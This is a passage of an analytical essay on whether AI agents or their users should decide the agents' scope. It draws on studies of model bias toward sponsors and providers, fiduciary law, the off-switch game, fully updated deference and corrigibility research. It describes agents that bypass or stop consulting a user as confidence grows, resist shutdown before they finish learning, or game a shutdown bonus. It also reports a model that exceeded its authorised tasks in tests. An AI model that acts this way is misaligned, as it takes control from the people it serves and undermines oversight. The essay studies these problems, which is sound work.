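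Catal and colleagues say they do not infer intent. A model may favour its provider's services because its training data included more of their documentation. Familiarity alone can have large effects. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, and never recommended an invented brand. The cause makes little difference to Mara's bill, but it affects the remedy, because if training data is the cause, the provider has no instruction to withdraw.

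### Do models favour AI, and will they favour sponsors?

An agent could also overrate AI in general, whoever made it. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. There is no known correct percentage to compare this with, so the researchers also checked the models' salary predictions against official US data. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%, but the AI jobs in the same matched pairs actually paid less than 3% more.

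Overrating AI jobs is different from overrating AI decisions. On decisions, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) mainly found that the models' biases were inconsistent.

Sponsorship is the channel a provider can most easily control. Wu and colleagues had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant and recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. The standing instructions asked the assistant to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it to. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who didn't.

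The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the results show what a company could get by adding a sentence or two, but not whether any company has done so. The models also differed greatly, which suggests that training can protect users if a provider wants it to.

Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the preference for sponsored flights in all of them. The request did not help when the sponsored product was itself harmful, such as the predatory lender that GPT-5.1 recommended in 71% of relevant cases in the original experiments.

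An agent can also steer a user by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with a simulated shopping agent and simulated preferences, so it offers no evidence about real people. But the idea applies easily to decisions about an agent's scope. For example, an agent could fairly ask Mara either how much time she loses to managing her savings or what she enjoys about it. The first question will draw out reasons to delegate the task, and the second will draw out reasons to keep it.

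None of these experiments tests what an agent says when asked whether it should have more authority over its user's life, and no published test seems to do so. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, classifies how users specify permissions and how systems derive and enforce them. It also examines five commercial agents and finds that they tend to offer AI safeguards as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

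The missing test wouldn't be hard to build. Researchers could give a model an invented user's record of good and bad decisions and ask whether her agent should take over her savings. They could then keep the record fixed and vary, one at a time, whether the agent comes from the model's own developer or a rival and whether its provider charges by the action or a flat fee. Any resulting difference in the advice would be a direct estimate of the bias.

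### When the adviser wants to manage the money

American savers have faced a version of Mara's problem for decades. Someone who leaves a job can keep her retirement savings in the employer's plan, usually a 401(k), or roll them over into an individual account. An adviser who recommends the rollover is often recommending a wider scope for himself, because he then manages the account for a yearly fee.

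Small differences in cost add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a saver's $200,000 would grow by 5% a year in her old plan and by 4% in a new account after the adviser's fee. After twenty years she would have about $531,000 in the plan or $438,000 in the new account, a difference of about $92,000. The rollover could still be right for her if the adviser invests better or stops her selling in a panic, but she would have to judge that when she knows least about him.

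US law can make an adviser a *fiduciary*, who must put the client's interest first. For retirement savings, a 1975 test determines who counts as one. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed*, the adviser must regularly give investment advice based on the client's particular needs, under a mutual agreement that the advice will be the primary basis for the client's decisions.

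A rollover recommendation fits this test badly, because the adviser may give it only once. He could owe the saver loyalty in every later conversation about her funds but not in the conversation that put him in charge of them. Successive governments have tried to close the gap:

- In 2016 the Obama administration replaced the test with a broader one, which a federal appeals court struck down in 2018.
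- In 2020 the first Trump administration kept the test but reinterpreted it to cover rollover advice.
- In 2024 the Biden administration issued a new rule that extended fiduciary duties to rollovers. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July and struck it down in March 2026.

The US Department of Labor (2026) then restored the 1975 test and said it had no current plans for another rule. It argued that the 2024 rule had made brokers and insurance agents fiduciaries even where they had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with the client. This is a serious objection, because people who buy insurance from a salesman usually know he is trying to make a sale.

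The remaining rules are somewhat tangled. According to FuturePlan, a retirement-plan firm, the department regards its 2020 interpretation on rollovers as void too. Antonakakis (2026), in *DOL Rollover Requirements Under PTE 2020-02 Remain in Effect*, stresses that the requirements of the 2020 exemption still apply. The two accounts seem compatible, because the exemption's conditions can still apply to advisers who are fiduciaries even if fewer advisers count as fiduciaries. According to Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks*, insurers and brokers will now rely largely on the old test and a 2005 advisory opinion. InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026) reports that separate best-interest standards from the securities regulator and the states also stay in place.

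Mara's agent would easily meet part of the old test, since it gives her tailored advice every day. But a provider could write into its terms that she must not treat the advice as the main basis for her decisions. And if a rule covered only regular advice, the agent's suggestion that it take over her savings could fall outside the rule, as the rollover does.

### Reasons for a provider to advise restraint

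A provider can also lose from a wider scope, because it may have to pay for what its software does. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund policy that didn't exist, and the airline eventually had to honour it. An agent that chooses surgeons exposes its provider to much larger claims than one that reorders detergent. This may be partly why OpenAI's dots need explicit consent before they change a password.

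A provider also loses trust when its agent makes mistakes. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people were significantly less willing to grant an agent permissions after it had made an error. A provider that expects Mara to stay for years therefore has reason to wait until the agent can do a job well before suggesting that she delegate it.

Both pressures work only when somebody notices the harm. If the agent takes over choosing the birthday presents Mara gives and picks tolerable ones, she has no grounds to sue and no mistake to resent, though she might have preferred to keep choosing them herself.

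Under a flat fee, the provider bears the cost of computing even when no one notices anything. In the earlier example, this cost halved the provider's profit from a wider scope. But the provider can reduce it by letting the agent do more while thinking less about each task, perhaps by using a cheaper model. Mara would then be delegating more to an agent that does each task less well.

### Four possible remedies

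Disclosure is the easiest remedy to put in place. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested it with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a book from a real catalogue in which a randomly chosen fifth of the titles was sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned participants in advance and labelled each promoted book "Sponsored", the chatbot figure was still 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

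The experiment showed influence more clearly than harm. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as the others. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. Many of the books may have suited them equally well. If so, the sponsor gained and the reader lost little. Mara has more at stake than a reader with a free book, so she might pay more attention to a warning. But she has no label to look for when the product on offer is the agent itself.

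In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver already knows the exact size of the bias, and the advice is still vague. Disclosing the bias therefore can't by itself restore the information lost to the conflict of interest. Disclosure would help Mara most if it showed that the bias was larger than she thought, because she could then stop relying on the advice.

**A duty of loyalty** would require the provider to give the advice it would give if it had nothing to gain. Mara could rarely prove a breach, because the advice in any one conversation might be defensible. A regulator could do better by running paired tests like those of Betley and colleagues and comparing thousands of answers. The rollover rules suggest that the duty would have to cover occasional advice about scope as well as daily advice about purchases, and that the provider shouldn't be able to escape it with a sentence in the terms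 of service.

A loyal agent may also give inaccurate advice. Its provider could sincerely but mistakenly believe that the agent should handle nearly everything, and the agent would then pass that belief on.

**A separate adviser** doesn't have the same fees to protect. Mara could show her agent's record to a rival company's model and ask what she should delegate. The rival has a reason to criticise her agent, but both companies gain if she delegates more to software. Lu (2017), who extended Crawford and Sobel's model to several advisers, finds that the most useful ones have small biases in opposite directions, though even together they can't reveal everything. Mara's sister would rather get letters from Mara than from a machine, so her bias is opposite to the companies'.

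It may also help to hide identities from the model doing the judging. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, two coding agents had to pick the best of several answers, all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. They favoured answers labelled with the names of stronger models and, less consistently, of their own company's models. The bias disappeared in both agents when they were instructed to load only the questions and answers. Mara could describe herself and her agent to a second model as A and B, list each one's record on each kind of decision, and ask which of them should make those decisions. The second model couldn't then favour AI or its own maker, unless the records gave the identities away. But the records come from the first agent, and they leave out what she enjoys.

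**Neutral pricing** would give the provider the same monthly profit at any scope. In the earlier example, it could charge €12 a month plus the computing at cost, and would earn €12 a month however much the agent did. This removes the incentive to sell more actions, but the provider also no longer bears the computing cost that discouraged a wider scope under the flat fee. If the wider scope keeps Mara as a customer for 50 months instead of 25, the provider's total profit doubles from €300 to €600. Under the flat fee, it would have stayed at €300. Neutral pricing can therefore strengthen the incentive to make her dependent, unless she can easily take her records to a competitor.

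Changing the pricing also can't remove a bias that has another cause. Claude favoured its maker in tests where GPT did not, although both companies sell subscriptions and charge business customers by usage. An agent might likewise favour a wider scope because of something in its training, even if nobody profited from it. Mara would then need the agent itself to have some reason to leave decisions with her.

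## Whether a competent agent has reason to keep deferring

Suppose Mara's agent gains nothing from a wider scope, doesn't favour its maker, and always picks what it expects to be best for her by her own standard. Its one remaining reason to leave a decision with her is that she may know something about her wishes that it doesn't. Computer scientists have used a simple game about an off switch to study how long that reason lasts as an agent learns more.

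### Acting, stopping or waiting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering one action and has three options. It can take the action at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

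Write $U$ for the action's value to the human and $\pi(U)$ for the probability that she allows an action of that value. The advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the robot's expectation. The first term is the expected value if the human decides, and the second is the better of acting and stopping.

Say Mara's agent could move her savings into a fund that she can't sell for five years. The move is worth 10 to her if she won't need the money, and −20 if she means to spend it on her father's care. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she won't need it. (The numbers are invented.) Acting at once is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times20=4$. If the agent asks and Mara always answers correctly, the move goes ahead only when it is good for her, which is worth 8. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is worth

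$$0.8\times0.9\times10-0.2\times0.1\times20=6.8.$$

The agent should therefore ask. Then it reads more of her mail and becomes 98% sure that she won't need the money.

| The agent's confidence that the move is good | Act at once | Ask a Mara who never errs | Ask a Mara who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.78 |

Mara's judgment is as good as before, but the agent now does better without her. On average, her veto would save 0.36 by stopping bad moves and lose 0.98 by stopping good ones. With these payoffs, the agent asks her only when its confidence is between about 18% and 95%. Above that range it acts without asking, and below that range it drops the idea without telling her.

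Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, waiting for the human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has reason to wait only for a human who never errs. They don't think this is always a flaw, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the toddler an off switch.

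They also study people who err mostly when little is at stake, which makes those people more useful to consult about a surgeon than about detergent. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how sharply the human's readiness to approve rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by waiting when it is unsure and her answers reflect what is good for her. If her answers were unrelated to what is good for her, the first term would be zero and her veto would be worth no more to the robot than a random interruption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, so the result doesn't depend on normal distributions.

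A designer could make an agent defer more by making it less sure of itself. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that unnecessary doubt reduces the value the agent can produce, and that this loss grows with the number of options it has.

### When the agent can predict the answer

The same reasoning applies when the agent considers widening its scope to include Mara's medical calendar. After three years of her mail, it may be able to predict her answer. If it is sure she would agree, asking produces the same result as acting and takes a minute of her time. If it is sure she would refuse, it has already taken into account anything it could learn from her refusal. It may still estimate that the wider scope would be better for her, and then respecting her refusal looks like a loss. In both cases her answer adds no information, so by the agent's estimate asking can't be better than both acting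 and stopping.

This result leaves out any harm that Mara suffers from not being asked, which doesn't depend on who judges better. In the savings example, the agent gains 0.62 by bypassing her when it is 98% confident, so if the harm is greater than that, it should go back to asking.

An agent may also have reason to bypass someone who makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider a person and an agent who each know something the other doesn't. In their example, the person wants the agent to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

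| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, she should approve only when she has version 2.0, and the average result is 1. The agent does better, averaging 1.75, if it asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, since the old code can at worst fail harmlessly.

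Garber and colleagues prove that an agent never needs to defer to a human if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Likewise, a human who knows everything the agent knows can make the decision herself without any loss. If the agent in the example could tell the human which code it had, she would approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of 2. Mara could set the scope herself with no loss of quality if her agent could pass on everything relevant in its records and she could take it in. Passing on only part of it is less reliable. In some of the games Garber and colleagues construct, limited communication makes the best-performing agent defer less.

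### Learning first and deciding alone

In the savings example, the agent could become more confident by reading Mara's mail, without asking her anything. Suppose that a month of reading would tell it correctly, 98% of the time, whether she will need the money. Reading first and then deciding alone is worth

$$0.8\times0.98\times10-0.2\times0.02\times20=7.76,$$

which is more than the 6.8 it gets by asking her now. After the month, it would be either more than 99% sure that the move is good or about 92% sure that it is bad, and asking her wouldn't pay in either case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their result assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants, and otherwise the robot might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

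Critics made this the centre of their objection, which they call the *problem of fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley group behind the off-switch game. The article on *updated deference* sets out the argument in steps:

1. An AI is unsure which of several goals is the right one, and believes that humans know.
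2. When humans reach for the off switch, it takes this as evidence that it has been pursuing the wrong goal, and it lets them.
3. However, it would do better by its own lights to observe the humans, work out the right goal, and then pursue that goal itself.
4. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.
5. If it can foresee this now, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished learning.

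Blocking the third step by making the AI believe that it can't learn the goal from human behaviour would also remove its reason to defer, because it would then learn nothing from humans reaching for the switch. If some doubt remains that no evidence could settle, the AI averages over the possible goals and acts as though it had a fixed one. The AI also has the same incentive to resist a change to its method of learning what humans want.

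None of this would harm Mara if the method worked, because an agent that knew exactly what she wants would do well by her standard whether or not it asked her. The article accepts this but objects that nobody knows how to specify a method that reliably leads to the right values. Mara's agent could learn from everything she has ever written and still be very sure of a slightly wrong idea of what she wants.

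*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers a person's preferences from her orders and acts on its own estimate. The researchers prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. In their simulations, the inferring robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best.

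That holds when the robot's model of the person includes everything she cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out of the model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did less harm and made the robot more obedient.

The missing feature might be that Mara enjoys choosing presents. An agent whose model covers only price, delivery and returns can't explain why she keeps that task for herself, so it counts her choice as an error. After enough such "errors", it would conclude that she isn't worth consulting. In the savings example, an agent that is 98% confident would consult only someone who errs less than about 4% of the time.

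Milli and colleagues propose a test that Mara's provider could adapt. A robot whose model includes the right features can nearly always find some set of preferences that would make a single order sensible. The robot therefore obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks how often it can find such preferences. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey but should err towards obedience for now. Mara would therefore have control while the agent's model of her is poor and lose it as the model improves.

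### Accepting correction whatever the estimate

The alternative is an agent that accepts correction even when it is sure the correction is a mistake. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and ensures that it and any agents it creates remain correctable. They doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make an agent corrigible. In their example, an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction wants to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

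They examined a method called *utility indifference*, which compensates the agent for being switched off. The agent normally pursues a goal $U_N$. After someone presses the button, it pursues a shutdown goal $U_S$ and also receives a bonus that depends on its earlier action $a$:

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a].$$

The bonus makes both cases equally valuable to the agent, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. If Mara's agent worked this way, it wouldn't give up any of her savings to stop her from taking them back.

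Soares and colleagues found two serious faults. One is that the agent wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to ensure that other software it sets up also stops when the button is pressed. For example, after Mara took back her savings, a trading program her agent had started might keep running.

The other fault is that the agent gains by arranging for someone to press the button after bad news. Suppose each month is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. If the agent doesn't interfere, it expects 5. If it can make Mara revoke its rights after every bad month, every month in which she doesn't revoke them is worth 10, and the bonus credits the agent with 10 for the other months too. It then expects 10, although her savings have done no better. Soares and colleagues left the problem open.

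Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a solution that ranks deference above usefulness. The agent maximises

$$U_A=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5,$$

where the terms stand for deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task, in that order. The deference term is +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it acts alone. In the savings example, asking at 98% confidence loses 0.62 on the task. With $\alpha_5=1$ and the middle terms left aside, any $\alpha_1$ above 0.31 outweighs that loss. Nayebi requires much larger gaps between the weights, so that waiting wins for any task whose stakes stay within a fixed limit.

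The agent then waits no matter how confident it is or how often the human errs. Nayebi also proves that combining everything into one ordinary reward can't guarantee all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. If the agent learns the separate terms only approximately, the probability that in a single step it fails to wait, lies or does something irreversible is at most proportional to the size of the approximation errors.

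Waiting before every action would bring back the permission prompts that people approve without reading. Mara's provider could instead let the agent act freely within its scope but always require it to wait before widening that scope. The agent would still have to judge what counts as widening, as it did with the dermatologist's colleague.

The truthfulness term also requires only that each statement be true, so an agent could argue for a wider scope by telling Mara only the facts that favour it. In Anthropic's experiment with analysts, the agents had orders not to misrepresent the data and still swayed most of the choices. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that still has an incentive to manipulate people will look for ways to do so that a rule against manipulation doesn't cover.

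Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and that an agent can be beneficial without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever she has reason to expect that letting it act would be worse than stopping it. Mara often won't switch it off in such cases, for the same reasons that her rights on loan were worth less than they seemed.

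*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch game works only for an AI that already pursues what a human wants, which nobody knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to convert any goal into one that makes the agent accept updates. This leaves a similar gap, because the original goal still determines whether the agent keeps people informed enough to know when to step in.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. It can therefore still have reason to ask once it can predict the answer, but only while the rewards favour asking. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful about training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility a stable result that further training reinforces.

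Current training doesn't reliably achieve this. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 partly because, in internal tests, it tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at completing complex tasks, so in this case greater competence did not make the model more likely to stay within its set scope.

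Even a perfectly corrigible agent might not let Mara decide its scope. Soares and colleagues wrote about correction by an agent's programmers, and Mara didn't program hers. If the agent defers to its provider above all, the provider can widen its scope and the agent will accept the change as a correction. For Mara to decide, a designer would have to rank her decisions about scope above the provider's and above the agent's own estimate of what she wants. The designer can't justify this by saying that she is the better judge, because the agent may one day judge better.

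## Reasons to keep the choice that do not rest on competence

Mara can admit that her agent would be better than she is at choosing which decisions to delegate, and still want to make that choice herself. That isn't obviously irrational, since most people would choose their own spouse even if a friend were a better judge of character. But wanting to choose for oneself isn't always a good reason to do so, and choosing what to delegate to software may seem less important than choosing whom to marry.

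### Raz's two conditions

In a 2006 article, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority is justified by what it does for the people who follow it. It has two main conditions:

1. The person would conform better to the reasons she already has by trying to follow the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
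2. The matter is one where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without the authority's help.

Mara has good reasons to buy detergent that is cheap and doesn't give her a rash. If the agent serves those reasons better than she does, and she loses nothing by not choosing the detergent herself, both conditions hold. The agent might also be better at finding her a husband, which would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because choosing him herself matters more than getting the best one. Raz has in mind laws and orders, which tell people what to do, whereas Mara's agent acts for her, but in both cases another judgment replaces the person's own.

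The competence argument relies only on Raz's first condition. It assumes that whoever predicts better should allocate, and does not address whether allocating is something a person should do for herself. Anyone who accepts the second condition can therefore reject that assumption without disputing the agent's skill.

However, the second condition doesn't list the matters that people should decide for themselves. Somebody has to say whether presents, savings or letters to a sister belong on that list. Whoever does this for Mara makes the meta-decision about which decisions she keeps.

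The agent might also be better than Mara at drawing up the list. Raz treats it as a real question whether, in a given case, deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly, and a well-informed agent could answer that question more accurately than she could. To keep the meta-decision without restarting the regress, Mara needs a reason to think that drawing up the list herself matters more than getting it right.

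Raz's reply to a more radical view doesn't provide a reason to keep the choice that is independent of competence. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts him with Robert Wolff, who held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Raz can answer that following a better judge is one way of using one's own judgment, as a walker does when she follows a map. This answer is most convincing when the walker chose the map. But Raz doesn't make consent a general condition of authority, so an agent that met both of his conditions might have a claim to decide things that Mara never handed over.

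### Reflecting on one's own motives

Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) offers one reason to leave the list with Mara. Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Mara may want to check her savings every evening and also wish she were less preoccupied with money. She could act on that wish by giving the savings to her agent.

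This account allows a great deal of delegation. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Dworkin counts this as compatible with autonomy because Odysseus gave up some freedom for his own reasons. Similarly, if Mara hands over most of her decisions after careful thought, she may be more autonomous than if she keeps choosing the detergent out of habit.

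Dworkin also requires *procedural independence*, meaning that nobody has subverted the person's reflection, for instance by manipulating her. An agent that argues skilfully for a wider scope might therefore reduce her autonomy even if she agrees with it.

But Mara can reflect on a division of decisions without having made it. The agent could draw it up and explain it, and she could think it over and endorse it. People come to endorse careers and religions that their parents chose for them, and they don't seem to lack autonomy for that reason alone.

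This objection is partly right. Dworkin's definition includes trying to change what one doesn't accept, so Mara's reflection must be able to affect the division of decisions. If she disapproved of it and could do nothing, she would have lost something important. But the agent could still write the first draft, because Dworkin's account supports her power to amend or reject a division more than it supports having her propose it.

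### Mill's contract

John Stuart Mill generally opposes interfering with choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he argues that the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. His reason is that we respect the man's voluntary choices for the sake of his liberty, and with this one he gives up all future use of it. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free".

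Mill adds that a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable. As long as Mara can take back the power to allocate, leaving it with the agent is some evidence that the arrangement suits her, though weak evidence if she rarely reviews the arrangement. Once she can't take that power back, the arrangement's continuation is no longer evidence that it suits her.

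Mill's argument concerns enforcement, so it would give Mara no reason to stop letting her agent allocate everything, even after thirty years, provided that nobody could hold her to the arrangement. The arrangement is also very far from slavery, because she can cancel it at any time.

People sometimes have good reasons to limit their own future choices, which poses a harder problem. Compulsive gamblers ask casinos to refuse them entry. Some people with bipolar disorder write instructions in advance for their treatment during an episode, because they expect to refuse it then. If Mara panics whenever markets fall, she might want an agent that she can't overrule during a crash. Refusing to enforce that arrangement in order to protect her freedom would block a choice she had thought through.

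Mill leaves some room for such cases. He accepts binding contracts about money, but doubts that any other contract should leave people no liberty at all to withdraw. An agreement about the savings would cover one subject for a limited time, on terms Mara could choose. A permanent transfer of the power to allocate would cover every subject, including whether the transfer should ever end. Mill's argument is strong against a permanent transfer, even if the agent would allocate perfectly. It gives Mara a reason to keep the right to revoke the agent's power, but no reason to do the allocating herself in the meantime.

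### Standards that depend on the division

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch argued in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) that by the time people make a deliberate choice, what they have been paying attention to has already settled much of it. In her best-known example, a woman thinks her son has married someone common and noisy. She behaves perfectly well towards her daughter-in-law throughout, but she makes an effort to look again and gradually comes to see her as spontaneous and fresh.

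How a person divides decisions with an agent also affects what she pays attention to. If Mara chooses the presents, she spends several evenings a year thinking about what her sister is like. If the agent chooses them, she will probably think about this less, and in time she may care less about it. The division she lives with may therefore affect the standard she uses to judge it in five years.

Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that the two possible futures look like this:

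| | By the standards she would have after keeping the presents | By the standards she would have after handing them over |
|---|---|---|
| Mara keeps the presents | 8 | 5 |
| Mara hands them over | 4 | 8 |

In each future she is satisfied with her own arrangement and would think the other one worse, so "whatever is best by her own standard" no longer picks out one answer. An agent could predict all four numbers perfectly and still not know what to do, because it would have to choose which future's standards to apply. For decisions like this, it isn't clear what it would mean for the agent to be the better allocator.

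One could object that this doesn't favour Mara either. If no answer is correct, her answer is no better than the agent's or one chosen by coin toss. And parents, schools and employers formed most of her current standards, usually without asking her.

Mara's answer wouldn't be more accurate than the agent's, as the objection says. But the agent's accuracy was the reason for giving it the choice, and that reason disappears if there is no correct answer. Mara still has a reason to keep the choice, because it affects who she becomes and she will live as that person. Some readers will find it obvious that this makes the choice hers, and others will want that defended. The argument also has a limited range, because routine choices, such as who buys the detergent, affect few people's characters.

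### Counting the wish to decide as one more preference

A defender of the agent could accept nearly all of this and change little about their position. The agent could treat Mara's wish to decide as one of her preferences and weigh it when allocating decisions. If she enjoys choosing the detergent enough to make up for her extra mistakes, a good agent will leave that choice to her.

The same reasoning applies to the meta-decision. Let $w$ be how much Mara values doing the allocating, measured in right choices a year. In the hundred choices described earlier, the agent's allocation gets 89.2 right and hers gets 86.2, so the agent should let her allocate when

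$$w>89.2-86.2=3.$$

This is a good answer for enjoyment, pride and habit. These are preferences, and an agent that ignored them would serve her badly.

Weighing Mara's wish against what she would lose is a poor answer if she has a claim to the final say. Suppose that $w$ is 2, and that Mara, who knows all the figures, says she will do the allocating anyway. By the formula, the agent should carry on, because her wish is worth less than the three choices she would lose. The agent would then be like a surgeon who gives a patient's refusal a generous weight, finds that the expected benefit of the operation is slightly greater, and operates. Even though the surgeon gave the refusal weight, he failed to respect it, because a refusal by a patient with mental capacity settles whether he may operate.

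The defender could make $w$ so large that nothing outweighs it. The agent would then defer whenever Mara wanted to allocate, as in Nayebi's design, which ranks deference above usefulness. But this concedes the point, because she would have the final say whatever the agent expected her to gain or lose.

Somebody also has to estimate any smaller weight. If the agent infers $w$ from her behaviour, a busy month in which she ignores the settings might lower its estimate from 4 to 2. She would then lose the power to allocate without having chosen to give it up.

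Few people would let a surgeon operate on an unwilling patient because he had never made a mistake, which suggests that the patient's right to refuse rests on something besides the risk of error. People who think that only outcomes matter can argue instead that refusals should bind doctors because doctors who weigh them make mistakes, and because patients would otherwise avoid hospitals. On this view, Mara's final say is a sensible rule while agents are unreliable, and the case for it weakens as they improve. But if the patient's right does rest on something else, treating Mara's wish as one more preference doesn't answer her claim.

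Her claim is strongest when the consequences fall mainly on her. If she also manages her father's medicines, he has an interest in how well they are managed, so her wish to decide counts for less.

### What people give up to keep a decision

Economists have measured how much people will pay to keep the right to make a decision. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had participants act as principals who could run a project themselves or delegate it to an agent. Whoever ran the project chose which version to pursue and how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. Each principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to put in for her to delegate.

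At that level of effort, she should be indifferent between keeping the project and delegating it. Each option is then a lottery with known prizes and probabilities. The researchers later presented the two lotteries without any decision right attached and measured each one's cash value to her. Someone who cared only about the money would value them equally. On average, principals valued the lottery from delegating about 17% more, so they had demanded that much extra before giving up the decision.

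*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a task with no conflict of interest. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner answering a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of the chances, they would have maximised their expected winnings by betting on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of the expected earnings from the bets.

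An earlier draft, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the set-up in more detail and reports slightly different figures. Most of the 108 participants saw each question for fifteen seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer before they knew they would be choosing bets. A winning bet paid \$20. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% their estimates implied. When the gap was over twenty points, they almost always took the better bet.

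The wish for control also varied a good deal between people, though the most common premium was zero. Of the 83 participants who had a chance to give up money to keep control, 26 did so at least once. Fifteen people gave up money at least once to bet on their partner instead.

Nobody has shown that people value allocating decisions as much as they valued control over these bets. If they do, Mara would give up 8% of the agent's 89.2 right choices, or about seven, to keep allocating. She loses only three by allocating badly, so an agent that treated her wish to allocate as a preference would let her. But the same agent would take the allocation away if she placed no value on doing it herself. If she had a right to allocate, she would keep it until she chose to give it up, however little she enjoyed it.

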